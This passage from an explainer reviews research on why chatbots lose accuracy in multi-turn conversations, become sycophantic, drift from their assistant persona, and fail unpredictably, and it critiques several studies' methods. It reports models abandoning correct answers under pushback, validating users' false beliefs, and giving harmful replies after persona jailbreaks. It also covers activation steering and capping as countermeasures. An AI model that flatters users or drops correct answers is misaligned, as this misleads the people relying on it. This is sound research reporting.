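Every model scored lower on every task when the request came in pieces. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, whose overall drop was close to the average.

| Task | Original message | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
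| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, sending the pieces together gave about 95% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

The paper's figures for the average loss measure different things. The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. The 39% in the abstract is an average of relative losses. For each model and task, the researchers divided the score for the split conversations by the score for the original message. These ratios average 61%, a loss of 39%. The plain averages in the results table are about 67 and 40, lower than the introduction's figures partly because models score badly on captions and summaries even when the request comes in a single message.

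The caption to the 2025 version's opening illustration also gives a figure of 35%, without explanation. This may be a comparison with the control, since dividing by the control scores instead gives a loss of about 36%. The final version replaces the 35% with 39%, the only one of these figures that readers can reproduce from the results table.

Stronger models lost nearly as much of their score as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its single-message score on average, and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

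Translation was an exception. When the user sent a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they had the whole text. Each new message only added to the translation, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the entire answer. Laban and colleagues therefore expect the problem mainly in tasks where the model has to write something, the request has at least three parts, and each new part can change the whole solution. This hypothesis is based on a few tasks, but it gives a way to identify risky requests in advance.

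### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that models can no longer solve some problems at all, or that they solve the same problems less often. To tell these apart, the researchers used the scores S from the ten runs of each instruction to define two measures:

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is therefore close to the model's best result on an instruction, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. The researchers calculate both for each instruction, then average each across instructions.

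The paper's example uses ten instructions. When each instruction comes in a single message, a model solves nine of them in every run and never solves the tenth, so its average score is 90, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 0. Suppose the average falls to 60 when the instructions are split over several turns. If the model solves six instructions in every run and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability is 90.

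Splitting a request over several turns affected the models' reliability much more than their aptitude. Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell by about 15%, from roughly 76 to 65 points, while unreliability rose by 112%, from roughly 24 to 50. With single messages, the better models were also more reliable, with an unreliability of 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the split conversations, unreliability rose to 50 for Gemini and 56 for Llama.

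The measures make the loss of aptitude look smaller than other measures might. On a task with only right and wrong answers, a model that solves an instruction in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as a model that solves it every time. If a model dropped from ten successes to two, the entire loss would count as unreliability. The results therefore show that models can still solve most of these requests some of the time, but they don't show that randomness causes the failures.

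Reducing the randomness of the model's output also helped much less in split conversations than with single messages. At a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, GPT-4o's unreliability on single messages fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In split conversations it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user ran at zero too. In practice, models are not perfectly repeatable at this setting, and one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. This makes it hard to predict from the request alone whether a particular conversation will fail.

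### Four proposed causes

After examining records of the conversations, Laban and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because models answer too early, make unfounded assumptions, rely too much on their earlier wrong attempts, and write overly long replies.

On the Python and arithmetic tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. A model that answers early could say that Jay needs three hours before the user mentions the melting, and it would then have to abandon that answer. But some of the difference in scores may come from the design of the simulation. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, so a correct first attempt is always on the last turn. If the researchers measured progress by the turns that took place, every correct first attempt would automatically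 fall in the last fifth.

A model that answers before it has all the details must assume the missing ones. If a user asks for a function that sorts a list, the model might choose ascending order and later write more code that depends on this choice. The researchers infer from the other patterns that such assumptions cause errors, but they did not count the assumptions or test what happens without them.

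The length of the answers suggests that models add to an old answer when they should replace it. This is plausible because their earlier replies are part of the input at every turn. In four of the tasks, final answers in split conversations were 20 to 300% longer than answers to single messages, and they grew with each attempt. The researchers call this answer bloat. Even correct Python programs from split conversations averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for those written in response to a single message.

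The researchers studied the effect of reply length by comparing runs of the same instruction by the same model. On the Python tasks, the runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 and those with the longest averaged 42.5. Four other tasks showed the same pattern, but for software commands the runs with the shortest replies scored worst. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, but a conversation that is already going badly may also lead to longer replies.

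Models also make less use of information from the middle of a conversation. In the summarization task, the user provides new documents at every turn. After eight turns, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries were to documents from the last turn and 13% were to documents from the first, but only 8% were to documents from the second turn and 8% to documents from the third.

### What restating the request recovers

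If models lose track of what the user said, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. In one, the user ends by telling the model its earlier answers were wrong, listing all the pieces of the request again and asking for another attempt. In the other, the user repeats all the previous pieces at every turn.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
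|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, earlier ones repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered 44% of the lost accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repeating the pieces at every turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively, though the paper reports 15 to 20%. Restating at the end worked better, but it is hard to use because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

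The final restatement contains the same information as the control message, but GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the restatement and 90.9 with the control, even though the 76.6 includes successes from before the restatement. The main difference is that the input still contains the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. This comparison is better evidence that earlier attempts do harm than the length of the answers is.

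It also supports the researchers' advice that users ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. Warning the model helped little. When a sentence in the system prompt told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification, its average rose from 59.1 to 60.2.

### Does the model misunderstand the user?

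In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are capable of the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. In their view, answering early is a reasonable result of training that rewards helpful replies and penalizes evasive ones. The misunderstanding starts when the user adds a detail without commenting on the model's draft. The user may be dissatisfied with the draft, but the model continues as if they had approved it.

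They express this by splitting the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, into two factors:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The sum is over everything the user might intend, I. The first factor is how likely the model is to give that response if the intention is clear, and the second is how likely it is to infer that intention from the conversation. Suppose a model solves 95% of the tasks it understands but understands only 60% of them. If it never succeeds by accident, its success rate is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. (These numbers are invented.)

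Liu and colleagues go on to argue that larger models can't solve the problem. When a user leaves out a requirement, the information isn't in the conversation, so the model falls back on what an average user would want. They point out that strong and weak models in the earlier experiment lost a similar share of their scores. (They put this loss at about 60%, but 60% is roughly what the models kept.)

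Missing information doesn't explain the drop in accuracy in the experiment, because the simulated user reveals every piece by the last turn unless the model succeeds earlier. Any misunderstanding that remains must come from how the model uses the information. The argument about missing information does apply to real users who never mention what they need.

To test their account, Liu and colleagues put another language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. A third model produced the mediator's guidelines by comparing failed conversations with single messages that had worked, using five instructions from each task. The table shows averages over the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

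| Model | Original message | One piece per turn | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Other aids helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A plain summary of the conversation raised its average to 54.7, and Mem0, a tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system has to recall facts and also work out how the user wants them applied.

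But the mediator both clarifies the request and removes the earlier wrong answers from the assistant's input. One of its guidelines is to collect details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. The improvement therefore fits Laban and colleagues' explanation equally well. A fairer test would add the rewritten request to the old conversation instead of replacing it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users all behave in much the same way, so the experiment also can't show that a mediator learns the habits of individual users, which is a large part of the theory.

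The poor result for plain summaries may also be specific to that method. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to condense the conversation in the background, keeping only essential information. They report that this narrowed the gap between single messages and conversations across 13 models, and cut tokens by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations.

### Simulated users and real ones

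Liu and colleagues also object that the simulated users are too passive. If a chatbot told a real person that Jay needed three hours, the person might reply that the answer left out the melting. The simulated user would usually just provide the next piece of the request. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of the conversations and found some corrections, but these were rare.

Laban and colleagues accept that their conversations don't represent real ones, and that revealing one small piece of an instruction at a time could be unfair to the models. To check this, they took 31 instructions, each split into eight pieces, and grouped the pieces into fewer, larger messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse with even two messages than with one. These instructions were more complex than most in the experiment, so the drop may be smaller for simpler requests.

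They argue that the experiment probably understates the problem. The simulated user is more cooperative than real users, because it states the goal at the start, eventually provides everything the model needs, and doesn't give up in frustration. The scoring also favors the split conversations, because a lucky early guess counts as a success.

This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because real users also notice mistakes and explain them, which could help a model recover (although pushback can also make a model give up a correct answer). The loss in ordinary use depends on how often each of these happens, and a simulation with one kind of user can't measure that. There is some evidence that incomplete requests are common. Laban and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which people asked to convey complete instructions through a chat interface included every detail only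 34% of the time.

### Newer models

Laban and his team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Results improved most in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks. The older models' 39% loss is measured against the original wording, whereas The Decoder describes the new test as a comparison with all the pieces in one message. Measured that way, the older models' loss was about 36%. If the newer models' 33% does use that comparison, they have improved by only about three percentage points.

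In Liu and colleagues' tests, however, GPT-5.2 lost nearly half of its single-message score when requests were split over several turns, a larger loss than that of the much older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2's score on Python tasks fell from 83.2 to 39.4. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell only from 98.3 to 78.4 on the same tasks, a loss of 20%, but it lost more than half of its score on database queries and software commands. Liu and colleagues used four of the original six tasks and put the pieces in a fixed logical order, so their averages are not directly comparable with those of Laban's team. Both sets of results date from February 2026 and do not cover newer models.

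## Why does a chatbot's conduct change during a conversation?

The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' experiment rarely contradicted the model, but real users do, and the model may then abandon a correct answer. In one example from 2023, GPT-4 correctly told a user that China produced the most rice in 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologized and changed its answer to India.

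Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user even when that makes its answer less accurate or its advice worse. Persona drift is a broader change in the assistant's character. The two can occur together, as when a chatbot begins by questioning a user's theory and ends up calling the user a pioneer.

### Early evidence of sycophancy

The rice example comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

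To find out whether human judges reward this behavior, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the judges' choice. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, but no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The judges also favored truthful replies.

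Optimizing for such preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of the three forms they measured decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

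### Agreement in recent models

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real use. The company sampled one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A typical example is Claude agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

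Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic suggests that this helps explain the high rate for relationships, where 21% of conversations included pushback, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. But at these rates, six extra percentage points of pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point, so more frequent pushback explains little of the higher rate for relationships unless it has a much stronger effect in those conversations. The grader also checks whether Claude maintains its position when challenged, so Claude has one more way to fail when users push back.

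Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to write training scenarios for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then gave these models the openings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The company did not train a comparison model without the new scenarios, so it can't say how much of the improvement the scenarios caused.

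Agreement is often appropriate, so a test that counts all of it as failure will overstate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement and sent them to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, they failed on 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. Because the messages were meant to be difficult, these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 9%.

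### What preference training adds

Even a small bias in the reward can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of reinforcement learning that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The new probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

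where r is the reward, β sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the old model, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the other 70%. If endorsements score one point higher than corrections and β is 1, training multiplies their weight relative to corrections by e, or about 2.72. Their share rises to 0.815 / (0.815 + 0.7), or about 54%. If corrections score one point higher instead, the share of endorsements falls to about 14%. Because preference training amplifies a tendency that the model already has, a model that started at 1% would reach only about 3% even if endorsements scored one point higher.

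Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts in which the user held a false belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the number of replies to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. These changes follow almost arithmetically from the difference in average scores, so the 30 to 40% figure is the more informative finding.

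In preference data, raters also favor replies that agree with the user, but only weakly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how strongly the preferred and rejected replies agreed with the user in three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable reply was favored by 2.3 points, so the choice of judges and instructions matters.

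Users' ratings can also mislead. The Decoder reports that people in harmful exchanges with Claude initially rated those exchanges positively. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after training on users' ratings had helped make the model flattering.

The problem persists when language models replace people. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded validating the user's views. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rules that either emphasized or suppressed each of 20 values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the values were emphasized and 36.9% when they were suppressed. However, the researchers had chosen values likely to produce this effect. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered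 it in others.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, the second how often it sides with the user's opinion (50% is neutral), and the third how often it validates users or avoids challenging them when giving advice.

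| Test | Model | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer abandoned | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreement with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
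| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After instruction tuning, every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference tuning. This percentage somewhat overstates the contribution of the earlier stages, because base models already score high. On opinions, Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference tuning, and 7.2 of those points came from preference tuning. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference tuning is the main source of sycophancy in these models.

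Preferences may also have entered through instruction tuning, because frontier models that had already gone through preference tuning wrote many of the example conversations. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence. Their findings may not hold for larger models.

### Finding a character in the activations

If sycophancy has a consistent representation inside a model, researchers can look for it by comparing activations. Yang and colleagues used 450 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks a question with two possible answers, A and B. They ran the model once with the letter that agrees with the user and once with the other letter. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences:

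v = average of [a(prompt, agreeing letter) − a(prompt, other letter)]

Here, a is the list of activations at the answer letter in one layer, and v is the resulting direction. The agreeing answer was A for half the prompts, so v doesn't simply represent a preference for one letter. The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it writes.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of method to character traits. It derives directions from descriptions of traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, according to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). Developers can use these directions to monitor a model, steer it, and detect changes in its character after further training.

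Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They asked the models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 replies for each role. Each role's vector was the average of the activations over the replies that fitted the role. In all three models, the vectors differed most along a direction with roles such as evaluator and consultant towards one end and bard and ghost towards the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluator end. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default assistant minus the average of the fully played roles. A reply's position on the axis is how far its average activations lie along this direction.

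The base version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions. Steering two base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. This suggests that post-training builds the assistant largely from human characters in the pretraining text.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed within the assistant's normal range when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They tended to drift when users demanded that they reflect on their own nature, made emotional disclosures or asked for a particular literary voice. Practical questions and well-defined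 tasks kept them within the normal range.

A regression on the wording of the user's latest message alone accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. Differences in subject matter may explain some of this, though, because messages about grief differ from messages about code, and the models sit at different points on the axis in the two kinds of conversation.

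The position of a reply also helps predict what the model will do next. In 2,750 openings, the model played one of the 275 roles while answering a harmless question, and the researchers followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the position of the first reply and the share of harmful second replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in that share between openings. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

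Predicting a single reply would be harder than these figures suggest, because they are averages over 440 requests. The instruction to play a role was still in the input when the second request arrived, so it could have influenced both replies. The experiment doesn't show how well position predicts bad conduct after an ordinary conversation has drifted gradually.

### Steering and capping

Yang and colleagues tested their sycophancy direction on 20 prompts that contained plausible but misguided beliefs. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 100.

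| Model | Sycophancy, unsteered | Steered away | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 23.0 | 16.8 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | 16.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | 16.2 | 41.8 |

Coherence changed by no more than three points. With so few prompts, only OLMo 3's reduction is clearly larger than chance would produce. The test didn't measure ability, so steering may have made the models worse at mathematics or other tasks.

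Constant steering also changes replies that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model moves too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is their position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 8, the minimum is 0 and the formula leaves the activations unchanged.

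Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around the models' safeguards. Overall scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the cap, so the benefit may be smaller on other tests.

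The evidence on ordinary drift consists of a few replayed conversations. In one, a user came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mind, and Qwen told them they were not losing touch with reality. With capping switched on, Qwen answered the same user messages more cautiously and encouraged healthier behavior. In two others, capped models suggested that isolated users seek contact with other people, whereas the uncapped models had encouraged their withdrawal.

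### Reward, imitation or a loosely held character

A learned reward for agreement explains why a model might side with the user. But the weights stay fixed during a conversation, so something in the text must turn this tendency into a change of conduct. One possible cause is that the model imitates its earlier replies, so that after agreeing five times it agrees again. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.7 relied on this by starting from a sycophantic conversation, which makes it harder for the model to change course.

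However, a model can be sycophantic without earlier replies to imitate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a single message, with no earlier conversation. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. This fits a learned tendency to agree with whatever the model can infer about the user, whether the model learned it from a reward or from example conversations.

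Earlier conversation itself affects a chatbot's conduct, and its length alone can't explain the effect. A long personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from a different user, while an equally long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered it by 1.5 points.

Another explanation based on length is attention decay, in which the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds and proposed attention decay as a contributing cause. This may well apply to a chatbot whose system prompt tells it to play a pirate. But Lu and colleagues found that models also drifted in simulated conversations with no system prompt.

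Those results fit better with the idea that the assistant's character is only loosely fixed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that post-training leaves the assistant underspecified, like a fictional character with gaps that the model fills from other text. An emotional or philosophical conversation could then bring out a different character even if the model had never been rewarded for agreeing. Capping supports this account because it changed the model's conduct while the user's messages and the network's weights stayed the same.

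A model can also return to its assistant character. After Qwen had played an information broker who dealt in insider tips, a series of practical questions brought it back towards the assistant, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. *ContextEcho* (2026) found similar drift and recovery in long coding sessions with 23 models. The models' manner and self-descriptions drifted, though their answers to factual questions barely changed. A single intervention largely restored the intended manner, but condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably restore it, which is further evidence against length as the main cause. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding, but their conversations had at most 15 turns, while one session in *ContextEcho* ran to 9,643 steps.

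A reward for agreement alone does not easily explain drift towards a mystical or theatrical manner, nor does imitation alone easily explain the profile experiment. The causes are harder to tell apart when a user keeps pushing for agreement, because they all predict that the model will give in. An experiment could keep the user's messages fixed and vary only whether the assistant's earlier replies agreed or disagreed. If the next reply followed the earlier ones, that would point to imitation. Repeating the test on the same network before and after preference tuning would show how much the reward adds.

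## Why is it hard to know in advance which requests will go wrong?

A model that usually succeeds can be harder to rely on than one that always fails. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) use addition to show why in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Nobody used the early models for addition, because they obviously couldn't do it. But a user who has seen a newer chatbot add 50-digit numbers may start to use it as a calculator. The chatbot might then get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly, or succeed with the first wording on a second try.

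### No rules to read

A programmer can read a calculator program's rule for carrying digits and know that it works for every pair of numbers. A language model has no such rule written down. It adds using billions of weights that it also uses to translate German and write poems. Researchers can recover parts of the mechanism, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a circuit that explains the model's behavior on some prompts may not explain it on others. Developers therefore learn what a model does mainly by running it, and they have to choose which prompts to test.

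Glitch tokens can make a model fail on prompts that look harmless and that nobody would have thought to test. In 2022, the vocabulary of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 included the token "TheNitrome". When researchers asked the model what it knew about TheNitrome, it replied that curry is a type of dish. When they put a space after "The", it correctly described Nitrome as a game studio. When asked to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "Distribute". A likely cause is that an algorithm added these strings to the vocabulary because they were common in one collection of text, but they then appeared too rarely in training for the network to learn how to handle them.

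### Wording, chance and hidden changes

Zhou and colleagues gave models each kind of task in 15 natural phrasings. Models with more post-training were less sensitive to the phrasing, but it still had some effect on both easy and hard questions. Some phrasings worked better on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so a user who finds a good prompt for a hard problem may get worse results by reusing it on an easy one.

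Newer models still have this weakness. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires success on ten close variants of an instruction. On word-count limits, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% under the stricter measure, and the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. If GPT-5 failed each variant independently 4% of the time, it would get all ten right only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). Its much higher score of 88.0% suggests that the failures cluster on a few fragile instructions. Rewording an instruction can help to find these, but it requires running the model on the reworded versions.

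Changing a word can also change the right answer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 46 open models on everyday cause-and-effect problems changed in this way, and found that the models could do well on one version and badly on the other. People showed similar inconsistencies. The models also made similar errors to one another, so testing one model on this kind of problem can suggest where another will fail.

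Because the model samples its responses, even a single wording needs repeated tests. A request that fails 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing one trial and about a 60% chance of passing ten in a row.

People outside the company that runs a model usually see only its input and output text. They can't inspect the weights and may not know when the weights change. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, mention occasional updates to both the weights and the system prompt. A user who tested a request last month may therefore be sending it to a different system today.

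### What people infer from a correct answer

Nobody can test a language model on every request, so people extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such extrapolations. Survey participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

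In one case, participants saw a model correctly work out which position Claire was playing after some soccer players swapped places. This made them more confident that it would get a nearly identical question about Alice right, but Llama 2 70B answered only the first correctly.

The researchers trained a small language model on the survey to predict people's beliefs, then compared these beliefs with the answers of eight real models. They scored each case as

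yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α is the weight on mistakes. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a person would use the model whenever b is above 50%. With α = 99, the person would require 99%.

GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, but the lowest at the 99% threshold, 0.379. The best score at 99% was 0.392, from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can cause false confidence when mistakes are serious, but a difference of 0.013, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, is weak evidence for that. The scores themselves are more informative, because at the 99% threshold almost all the weight is on questions the model gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 therefore means that people would have given strong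 and weak models alike roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions they failed.

Failures may be hard to predict partly because people assume that an AI system's abilities go together as a person's do. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can nearly always add. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect the same of AI systems, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

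People also seem to adjust too little to the errors they see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five contained planted errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. At a 90% success rate, that chance is worth 45 cents, and the average bid was 27. At 50%, it is worth 25 cents, and the average bid was 21. Participants had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their own skill may have narrowed the gap between the bids.

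The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was only about a cent and could have been due to chance. They suggest that people may tolerate strange errors if the pattern is clear, just as they accept that a calculator can't hold a conversation.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn to anticipate a model's failures. They gave 20 people descriptions of where GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old model, tended to fail. Before and after the lesson, participants decided whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen got better at anticipating its failures. On questions about global facts, participants' accuracy rose from 13% to 87%. On moral scenarios, it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because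 people applied descriptions that didn't fit. The study had no comparison group, and most participants came from the researchers' own circle of doctoral students and friends.

As models improve, there may be fewer failure patterns to teach users. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills where a model got at least one problem in three wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. The rest of GPT-4o's errors were on skills where it usually succeeded, so advising people not to use it for those skills would mostly deprive them of correct answers.

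A model's own predictions of whether it will succeed are not reliable either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that current models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and remained so after repeated failures, although some Claude models became much less overconfident.

### Errors on easy tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether users could at least rely on models for easy requests. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families addition problems, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They rated each item's difficulty by the share of people expected to fail it.

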